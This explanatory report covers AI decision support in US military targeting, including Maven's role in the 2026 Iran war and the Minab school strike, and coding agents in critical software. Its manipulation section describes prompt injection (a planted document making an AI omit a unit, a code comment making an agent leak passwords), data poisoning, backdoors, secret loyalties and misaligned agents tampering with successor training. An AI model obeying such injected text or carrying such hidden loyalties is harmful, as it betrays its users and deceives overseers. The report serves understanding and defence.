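# Using AI systems in military planning and critical-infrastructure code, and the risks when such systems are manipulated

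## How AI came into war planning and infrastructure software, and what manipulating it means

Armed forces and software companies now give AI systems work that trained staff used to do by hand. Military staffs use them to sift surveillance footage, pick out possible targets and compare ways of striking them. Programmers use them to write and repair code. Some of that code runs critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, transport, finance and communications, whose failure would endanger a society. In both settings, a person usually approves the output. Manipulation means deliberately changing an AI system's inputs, what it has learned or what it runs on, so that it serves someone other than its rightful users. This happens before the person reviews the output.

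### Decision support and the targeting cycle

A decision-support system is software that gathers information and recommends options to a person, who makes the decision. Militaries use such systems mainly in the targeting cycle, which runs from finding a possible target, through checking and approving it, to striking it and assessing the result. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence think-tank RUSI, AI tools in that cycle fuse intelligence from different sources, spot and track objects and people, draft and rank courses of action, match weapons to targets, estimate harm to civilians and examine the site after a strike. RUSI says that no algorithm turns raw data directly into a finished, approved target. The tools vary in how much they do on their own, and several Western militaries require only an "appropriate" degree of human involvement, a standard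 open to dispute.

The US military adopted these tools because it was collecting more imagery than its analysts could review. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think-tank, reports that in Iraq and Afghanistan some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. It also cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to such problems. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place. The project's best-known product is Maven Smart System, which combines sensor feeds and AI detections on one map that staff can use to plan and order strikes.

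Much of the AI in Maven is computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and code and produce text or code in reply, came later. In November 2024, Palantir and the AI company Anthropic announced that they would bring Anthropic's model, Claude, to classified networks. CSIS reports that such models let analysts using Maven ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. They also give adversaries more ways to manipulate the system. An adversary can mislead a vision model only through what its sensors pick up, but can mislead a language model by writing a document that it processes.

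Maven has spread quickly. Vincent (2025), in DefenseScoop, reported more than 20,000 active users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and above 100,000 by 22 September, after the war with Iran had begun. If the counts are comparable, use rose fivefold in sixteen months. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and NATO had already bought its own version. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its licences from 1 October. Most of these users probably never choose a target, since Maven also handles general battlefield management and intelligence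 sharing with allies, so the count is better read as the number of people who now get their picture of events through one piece of software.

### Coding agents

Large language models can write program code because code is text. The first tools of this kind suggested how to finish the line a programmer was typing. A coding agent is a large language model that reads a project's files, writes code and runs commands with little step-by-step direction. When someone asks it to fix a fault, it finds the relevant files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Its ability to run commands matters most for security. It often runs them with the programmer's own permissions, so whoever steers the agent can reach whatever the programmer can.

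AI generated about a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024 and half by late 2025, according to Jacobs in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the share at 75% in April 2026 and said that engineers approve the code. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that by October he was calling that number "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code Google touches.

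Anthropic reports the highest share of AI-written code, though it also sells the tool that writes it, Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code going into the company's products before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, and more than 80% by June 2026. The company's stock-market prospectus later put the share at more than 90% of all code contributions for September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes, or state how much of the code reaches users without human edits.

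Other companies report lower shares of AI-written code and define them more loosely. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* lists their figures: more than 65% of new code at Snap, 60% at Airbnb, around half at the stockbroker Robinhood, and 30 to 40% at the property firm Compass. Some of these companies count new code, some count code they have shipped, and some count anything an AI assisted with. The broadest survey is by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools. Its 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which also notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

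None of these figures comes from a grid operator, a water company or a maker of industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and breakers. It is unclear how much AI-written code such equipment contains. But utilities also run operating systems, cloud services and shared code libraries written by others, so AI-written code can reach them even if their own engineers never use a coding agent.

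### Four routes of manipulation

An attacker can manipulate either kind of system in four ways, which differ mainly in what the attacker needs access to. The examples that follow are hypothetical.

The simplest way to manipulate an AI system is to feed it false data. The attacker doesn't change the software, which processes the false data correctly. An army might park dummy missile launchers where enemy drones will film them, so that the other side's software marks them as targets. In software development, someone might file a bug report describing a fault that does not exist, and a coding agent might change a working security check to fix it. The attacker needs access only to something the system observes or a record it relies on, though getting into a closed military database is much harder than building a decoy.

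Prompt injection means placing text where an AI system will read it, so that the system follows it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives both its user's orders and the material it works on as text, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Unlike false data, which misinforms the system about the world, an injected instruction changes the task the system carries out. A document left for enemy troops to capture could contain an instruction for any AI assistant to leave a certain unit out of its summary. A comment in a public code library could instruct a coding agent to send the programmer's passwords to a stranger.

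An attacker can also alter the model itself, usually in training. Data poisoning is adding material to a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. It can create a backdoor, a behaviour hidden from the model's maker or user that appears only when a trigger, such as a word, an image or a circumstance, sets it off. In principle, it can also create a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests across many situations without a fixed trigger. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on this kind of attack, gives one military example and one software example. In the first, a drone behaves normally until it detects a particular marking on the battlefield, and then fails to engage. In the second, a coding model detects that it is working on US government software and inserts subtle weaknesses. Unlike a false record, which stops causing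 harm once it is corrected, a poisoned model carries its fault into every copy and every task until someone finds it.

The last route is through the software around the model. RUSI describes Maven as a Palantir platform, hosted by Amazon Web Services, into which outside models are plugged. A coding agent likewise comes with an editor, extensions and an update service. Someone with access to a military map program could shift a coordinate after the model has produced it and before the officer reads it. Someone who takes over the update channel of a popular coding tool could run commands on the machine of every programmer who installs the next version. The second example is a supply-chain attack, which reaches many victims by compromising a component, tool or supplier they all rely on. The company that maintains the software could also use this route without having to break in, and its customers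 may have no way to check what it changes.

Real attacks can combine these routes. For instance, an injected instruction may lead a coding agent to install a doctored tool, and either label would then fit.

### Error, misuse and manipulation

Most failures of these systems are accidental. A US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed nearly 200 civilians in 2026, and RUSI attributes it to what appears to be faulty historical data and a lack of human diligence. On that account, the strike was an unintended error, whatever part AI tools played. Coding models also make mistakes. According to The Decoder, Anthropic judged Claude's code to be somewhat worse than its engineers' code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026.

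Misuse by an authorized user is also distinct from manipulation. Examples are a commander who orders an unlawful strike using a system that works as designed, and a programmer who asks a coding agent for malicious software. In both cases the system is following its intended user's instructions, and the remedies are law, discipline and limits on which requests the system will carry out.

The three can look identical from the outside. A wrong coordinate looks the same whether a clerk mistyped it or an intruder changed it, and a planted weakness in a program may be indistinguishable from an ordinary bug. Telling them apart takes records of who changed what and when. The difference matters because testing on typical cases reduces honest mistakes, but someone who knows the tests can prepare a manipulation that passes them. Overreliance, which is accepting a machine's output without the check the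 user is supposed to make, lets both errors and manipulation through. Staff who skip that check will accept forged records as well as outdated ones.

### Integrity, and how Banerjee and Aarne classify attacks

Information security aims to protect confidentiality, availability and integrity. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, availability means that systems keep running, and integrity means that a system and its data are free from secret or unauthorised changes. Confidentiality fails if a spy copies a target list, availability fails if the server crashes in mid-operation, and integrity fails if someone alters an entry on the list. Staff notice a crash at once, but they may never notice the altered entry.

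Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI integrity has been neglected compared with confidentiality and availability. Outages cost companies money, so the market gives them a reason to maintain availability, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. They found no equivalent for integrity. Their definition of integrity covers the weights, the training data and the infrastructure for training and running the model. Military staff and software teams face a broader problem, because a decoy in front of a camera or an instruction hidden in a document can produce a wrong answer without altering any of these.

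Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage from model subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Developers can spot this fairly easily because they measure performance all the time, and Banerjee and Aarne think such attacks are unlikely for now. Subversion makes the model work for the attacker. Its three kinds, from least to most worrying to them, are systematic ideological bias, basic backdoors and secret loyalties. Ideological bias shows up everywhere, so an evaluator can find it by asking enough political questions. Basic backdoors are already feasible and are harder to find, since they can stay inactive throughout testing.

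There is no firm line between a backdoor and a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne write that the method of attack may be the same in both cases, and that the difference lies in how capable the model is. Poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a stronger one a goal that it pursues with some cunning. They judged that the models of the time lacked the intelligence, awareness of their own situation and capacity for independent action that this would require, but expected that to change in the near future. The capacity for independent action, at least, is growing fast. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found Anthropic's Mythos Preview able to work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure.

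An attacker's options depend on the stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns from enormous collections of mostly public text and code, so outsiders can publish poisoned material and hope that the developer collects it. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control what survives the developer's filters. Post-training shapes the model's behaviour with smaller and mostly private datasets, so poisoning them generally requires an insider. However, an insider can study the filters, and companies probably vet this data less strictly. Tampering directly with finished weights tends to leave traces. Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned that an attacker could swap the whole model for a poisoned copy, and they propose signing each saved version cryptographically and verifying it at every stage.

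They name four kinds of attacker:

- Nation-states, which they consider the most likely, with money and skilled teams but also reason to fear retaliation if someone traces the attack to them.
- Insiders, moderately likely, from junior engineers with direct access to training up to executives who can override security controls.
- Misaligned AI agents, meaning AI systems with goals their developers did not intend, which might tamper with the training of their successors.
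- Terrorist organisations, moderately likely to try and less likely to succeed, since their means limit them to crude poisoning of public data.

Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off the list because they think corrupting a model is less profitable than ransomware or data theft. That is plausible for poisoned training data, but much less so for prompt injection or a doctored coding tool, which require few resources and can give direct access to the passwords and data that criminals already know how to sell.

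## Maven Smart System in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons for them. Public demonstrations, officials' speeches and Palantir's documents show how a target moves through the system, but they don't trace any particular Iranian target.

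### From sensor to strike

Maven's software combines data from different sources, such as drone video and satellite photographs of a mobile missile launcher and its crew's intercepted radio traffic. CSIS, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. People decide which feeds to connect and where to send the drones, but the software now does most of the collating. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff once spent 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it.

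Computer-vision models then search the video and draw a yellow box around the launcher. The models were trained on millions of labelled images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The box means that the object resembles the launchers in those images, not that it works, belongs to a particular side or is real rather than a decoy. An analyst checks the picture and confirms or corrects the label.

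The launcher now appears on a map. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson describes the display as Google Earth for war, where white dots are labelled with their coordinates, their elevation, what is there and whether it is friendly. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The software draws all of this, and the analyst compares the launcher with whatever else is known about the area and decides whether to propose it as a target.

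If the analyst does, a recommendation tool proposes a ranked list of aircraft or other units for the strike, with munitions. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares the candidates by time to strike, distance and fuel. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven also generates courses of action, including the direction of attack. A person chooses from the options the software has listed and ranked.

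Officials say the least about how targets are approved. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A paper on decision-support systems from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with the remark. The approving officer has to judge whether a target is lawful and how many people a strike might kill. Maven can show the officer the imagery and the civilian population nearby. Public accounts do not specify how many officers review a target, how long they take or how often they refuse.

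After approval, the user can order the strike from the same screen. Stanley said staff previously worked across eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. After the weapon hits, drones and satellites photograph the site, and staff judge whether the launcher was destroyed. If they think it survived, it can go back on the list.

### What the language model added

Maven was already a working targeting system when Palantir connected it to Claude in late 2024. Claude handled questions, documents and lists of detections through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, a layer of software between Maven and the model. CSIS describes several of the platform's tools, based on unpublished Palantir documents. One lets users upload documents and ask questions about them, another provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information and software, and a third lets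 staff build small automated functions without writing code.

Klare gives the fullest account of how this affected targeting. Commanders could ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting, adds that Claude and other language models helped identify possible targets from satellite and drone data, and that the technology helped staff prepare one-page reports for their superiors. CSIS is more cautious and treats Palantir's demonstrations as a glimpse of how the tools might work, so it remains uncertain how many of these uses were routine in Iran.

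An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles the military's imagery, told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the claim but cites no measurement to support it.

The language model's output is also harder to check than a yellow box. An analyst can look at the picture inside the box and see whether it shows a launcher or a milk lorry. A ranked list or one-page report doesn't show what the model left out, so the analyst can find an omission only by going back to the source material. Terrill reports in Military Times that, according to defence officials, Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Any of those pages could contain a prompt injection, and checking them all would mean 60 pages a day for each of Maven's 100,000 users, most of whom are not intelligence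 analysts.

MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a Pentagon spokesperson confirming that the department has since stopped using Anthropic's products, including Claude, after a dispute over limits on their use. The BBC's sources said Claude was still supporting operations against Iran the week before. Other models appear to be taking over its tasks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes a fast-tracked move to frontier models tuned for military use.

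### The pace of the strikes

CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed.

| Time since the war began | Total targets struck | Average per day since the previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 | CSIS |
| 96 hours | more than 2,000 | about 330 | Terrill |
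| 32 days | 11,000 | about 320 | Democracy Now! |
| 38 days | more than 13,000 | about 330 | Klare |

All the totals are rounded figures from the US government, so the averages are rough. But the first day's rate was about three times that of any later period, and the rate then hardly changed for five weeks. This looks like a prepared list followed by a steady campaign. None of these sources states how many of the targets AI found first and how many were already on file.

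The final total of 13,000 comes from a White House statement of 8 April, which listed more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Those categories make up less than two-fifths of the total. The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military one, while The New York Times and others reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

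Maven seems able to propose targets far faster than the military can strike them. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the imagery agency, said in March that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. US forces took a day to hit 1,000 targets. If his figure is right, weapons and human approval limit the pace of strikes, and any pressure to go faster will fall on them.

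### How much time for each target

The best-known measure of Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In 2023 and 2024, the corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Such a cut could leave much less time to review each target. Twenty people working round the clock would have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 person-minutes in a day, or 28.8 person-minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Two thousand people would have 48 person-hours for each.

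This is an illustration and not an estimate of what happened in Iran. The size of the Iran cell isn't public, and several headquarters may have shared the work. The smaller figure also assumes that each person works 24 hours a day, and with 12-hour shifts it drops to 14.4 minutes. On later days, at about 330 targets a day, the same 20 people working 24 hours a day would have had nearly an hour and a half for each target.

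Staff also prepared many of the targets before the war. CSET notes that the US military has for decades planned each day's air sorties on a 72-hour cycle, so planners who followed it would have started on the first day's strikes before the war began. That preparation may still have been quick. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in March that planning about 1,000 targets in 2003 took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person had done equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Working 12 hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and others presumably reviewed the work, but by his account preparing targets also took much less time than it had in 2003.

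Cukor's remark about collating data suggests that time for analysis fell less than total time did. If staff in 2003 really spent only 3% of their time on analysis, they did less than an hour and a half of it in 48 hours. A Maven user who no longer has to collate anything could spend all 28.8 minutes on analysis, so analysis time would have fallen to a third rather than a hundredth. This is probably the fairest defense of the smaller cell, but it assumes that the software collates correctly. People who assembled a target file by hand also had a chance to notice that two sources disagreed.

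Critics told a hearing in Washington in September that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think-tank, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" because people defer to the machine. One cannot tell from arithmetic whether that happened in Iran. The share of proposed targets that officers rejected would be much better evidence, but the Pentagon's public figures do not include it.

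### Does Maven make targeting more accurate?

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Now they see the sensors, friendly forces and civilians on one map, and software counts vehicles, a task that used to tire them out. Cooper said AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions" faster than the enemy can react. The argument is reasonable, since overworked people with incomplete files also strike the wrong targets. But CSIS's evidence concerns speed and staff numbers, and much of it comes from Palantir or from officials who run the programme. Neither CSIS nor Stanley gives an error rate for the models used over Iran.

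The available accuracy figures are old. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's algorithms. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites Manson as writing that the first models' detection accuracy fell below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. A vision model learns what a vehicle looks like against the backgrounds in its training images, so different ground or weather can cause errors. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises, so these percentages should not be applied to 2026.

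Even a correct detection can lead to an attack on the wrong people. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven's AI detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people drew the wrong conclusion about who was inside.

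Shabibi's investigation, which The Intercept published in November 2026 with the monitoring group Airwars, also tries to measure the effect on a whole campaign. Manson reports that Maven's AI arrived in Somalia in December 2017, and Airwars compared the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny reports that strikes attributed to US forces rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

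Most of that rise goes with the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, while total deaths more than tripled. The strikes also had causes other than Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without AI.

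The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare strikes that involved Maven with strikes that did not. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn*, the version on Airwars' own site, that the same secrecy covers Iraq and Syria, where the Pentagon introduced Maven in the same month. The study therefore cannot show that AI increased civilian harm, but it is evidence against the claim that AI visibly reduced it, because any benefit in Somalia was too small to offset the other changes.

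A proper test would need the Pentagon's records, and the offices best placed to run one have been cut back or closed. According to SoylentNews, the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, reported in March 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office and closed the department's centre for civilian protection.

### Other armed forces

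NATO's Allied Command Operations uses a version of Maven that the alliance acquired in March 2025. Poland signed its own contract on 27 November 2026, as Adamowski reports in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026). Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026) puts the price at about $300 million over five years. Poland's defence minister said that the servers, information and access keys would stay exclusively with the Polish armed forces. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* points out that this determines where the data is kept, but not who writes and updates the software. The Dutch army is seeking a European alternative by 2028.

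Israel built its own targeting systems. The magazine +972 reported in 2023 and 2024 that the Gospel recommended buildings to bomb in Gaza and Lavender marked individual people as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The Israeli military disputed this and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, the calculation for Maven may overstate how long staff would spend on each target, because it gives only the time available to them.

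The public evidence on China is more about research than operations. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the Chinese military's main research academy, had adapted an early version of Meta's freely available Llama model to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. In 2025, Reuters reported that a team at Xi'an Technological University said its system, built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Neither report shows Chinese forces using these systems to choose real targets. But a military that builds on a public model inherits whatever someone may have hidden in it, and an adversary can study a copy for as long as it likes.

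### More users and more feeds

In the autumn of 2026, Maven became available to far more of the US military. Until then, the Marine Corps' licence covered only certain commands, on the Pentagon's secret-level network. Since 1 October, personnel at every level of the covered commands, including the reserves, have been able to get accounts on any network they are already authorised to use. A source told Vincent that this includes the unclassified, secret and top secret versions. According to Harper, the Pentagon is also extending Maven to the National Guard Bureau.

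The system is also taking in more kinds of data. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that Maven is spreading into logistics, force readiness and budgeting. The Marines have replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application. In the two planning processes CSET studied, the main obstacle to AI was that individual units kept much of the necessary data in slides and home-made spreadsheets. CSET recommends making that data available to the software.

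The reporting on the Iran war describes no case of anyone manipulating Maven, so the risk has to be judged from how the system works. Someone could steal the login to any account, or an insider could misuse it. If one account in 10,000 were compromised, that would have meant two accounts in May 2025 and ten in September 2026. Most of those ten could probably do little to affect targeting, since a supply clerk, for example, doesn't need a targeting officer's permissions.

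The new data feeds may matter more than the new users. A false figure in a unit's spreadsheet used to mislead only the few people who opened it. When the spreadsheet feeds Maven, the figure can reach planners who have never heard of the unit, and a language model may include it in a summary without naming the source. Staff who moved data between eight or nine systems worked slowly, but they could catch an entry that did not fit. A shared map removes some of those chances. It also shows errors to many more people, one of whom may spot them, and it could give investigators a single record of who changed what.

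That safeguard depends on people seeing the information before anyone acts on it. According to SoylentNews, Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, which no human would help produce or distribute. He added that his agency wanted to use this "for everything, not just targeting". The first person who could notice a false entry would be whoever reads the finished report.

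## The Minab school strike and what a false target record can do

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The strike was an error that began with a false record. A Pentagon database listed the school as a military site, and nobody corrected the entry at any stage between the target list and the missile launch. Nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone tampered with the intelligence behind the strike, but a false record planted by an enemy would have faced the same checks.

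The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of the details come from unnamed officials. The Los Angeles Times ran Bloomberg's two main articles, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (June 2026) and *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (September 2026). CNN published its own findings in July.

### How the record went wrong

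The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school kept some connection with the Guard as one of more than 30 schools set up for families close to the Guard and other state institutions, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Its pupils included both local children and the children of officers at the base.

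In 2019, a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a digital tool that was not linked to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Pentagon treats as its authoritative record of foreign military sites. The New York Times reported that the analyst also told one other person. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody changed the database.

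MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering data by hand. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, wrote in 2020 that it had "long-standing deficiencies". Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that at least two of the systems in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to the targeting database. An analyst who spotted a mistake therefore had to get the correction into a second system before it could affect a strike.

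Early in 2026, the military had to quickly update its records on thousands of Iranian sites. CNN's sources said analysts began with mobile targets and those most dangerous to US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. Fixed sites came later because they don't move, and many records were still out of date when the war began. IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*, which summarises CNN's report, says the intelligence on many targets was more than a decade old.

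Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. According to an account of the same report by Antena 3 CNN, a Romanian broadcaster, a senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before it could go on the list. Senior commanders gave that approval, and two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency".

Planners then loaded the Minab site into Maven along with other possible targets. The Guard's naval arm was high on Central Command's list, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Staff used to spend hours drawing up such recommendations, which includes judging how each target serves the operation's aims. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of that work to several minutes.

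Accounts of the school's label differ. Bloomberg's sources said the database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Newser, summarising The Washington Post, reports that the building was listed as a factory and that someone may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. Either label would have made it look like a military target. Senator Kaine's office (2026), in a letter to the defense secretary, wrote that the school was on lists of "verified targets".

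On the morning of the strike, staff at the school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to ask them to collect their children. Some children were still waiting when the missiles hit. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawks hit the building and its grounds, while the Associated Press could not establish how many weapons hit the school itself.

The counts of the dead differ too.

| Who counted | Total dead | Children | Reported by |
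|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | IBTimes UK |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 identified by name | Associated Press |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 | Straight Arrow News |

Many reports repeat a figure of nearly 200 dead, which is close to the Iranian count. The Associated Press says state media reported a total of 168 dead, whereas CNN gives 168 as the number of children killed. If 168 was the total, it matches the top of Airwars's range. Bloomberg also wrote of nearly 200 dead in June, but by September it was reporting more than 150, including at least 123 children.

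### What investigators blamed

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from an accumulation of small decisions. The earliest failure was the outdated target record. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years. That would date it to about 2019, after the fence, the pitch and the painted walls had appeared. If this is right, even the old images showed signs of a school, and the failure was partly that nobody checked for them. CNN's figure of more than ten years would date the intelligence to before the fence appeared.

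The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets and made it harder to correct the record. CNN's sources said that senior Pentagon leaders had pressed for targets quickly, and that Central Command's leaders did not resist. Updating target records can take a long time. An effort that began in 2017 to update several thousand outdated targets in North Korea needed new satellite imagery and other intelligence, and the critical targets alone took more than a year.

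The military also had far fewer people whose job was to look for civilians. After a US drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to map where civilians were, estimate how many might be present and suggest safer ways to strike. About 200 people once did this work, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the number by roughly 90%. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News says the command later refilled a handful of posts. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, which officials attributed to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine.

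*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) quotes current and former officials who think the dismantled civilian-protection policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the preceding year. Bloomberg's sources were less sure that the policies would have saved the school. Wes Bryant, a former official in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that the cuts also halted the office's work on updating the no-strike lists of hospitals, schools and other protected places, which staff already knew were out of date.

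The finding on AI concerns overreliance. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain this expectation. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

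In the Minab strike, some staff trusted Maven to perform a check that nobody had assigned to it, which differs from the usual worry that an officer will trust a machine's answer too much. An officer who thinks the software has done a check has no reason to do it by hand or to refuse to sign without it. The clean display may have encouraged the mistake, since a site on a map that merges so many sources looks as though those sources agree about it. The Minab label may have come from a single old entry.

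CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are slightly at odds. If the databases already carried warnings about the age of the intelligence, staff should not have needed Maven to find it. Perhaps the commanders who overrode the warnings and the staff who trusted Maven were different people. Or warnings may have been so common, appearing on most of the Iranian records, that a warning on any one record gave no reason to stop and check it. The published accounts don't settle this.

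Early reports blamed people. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people outright. Bloomberg's later findings are consistent with this. Maven appears to have worked as designed, and the people around it misjudged what the design included. According to Focus' *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's article, one Pentagon official involved in the inquiry said that Minab had shown the danger of overconfidence in intelligence.

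### The official response

The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September. The Pentagon said the incident was still under investigation, and a senior administration official said the United States does not target civilians. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused the strike, but he also suggested, without giving evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

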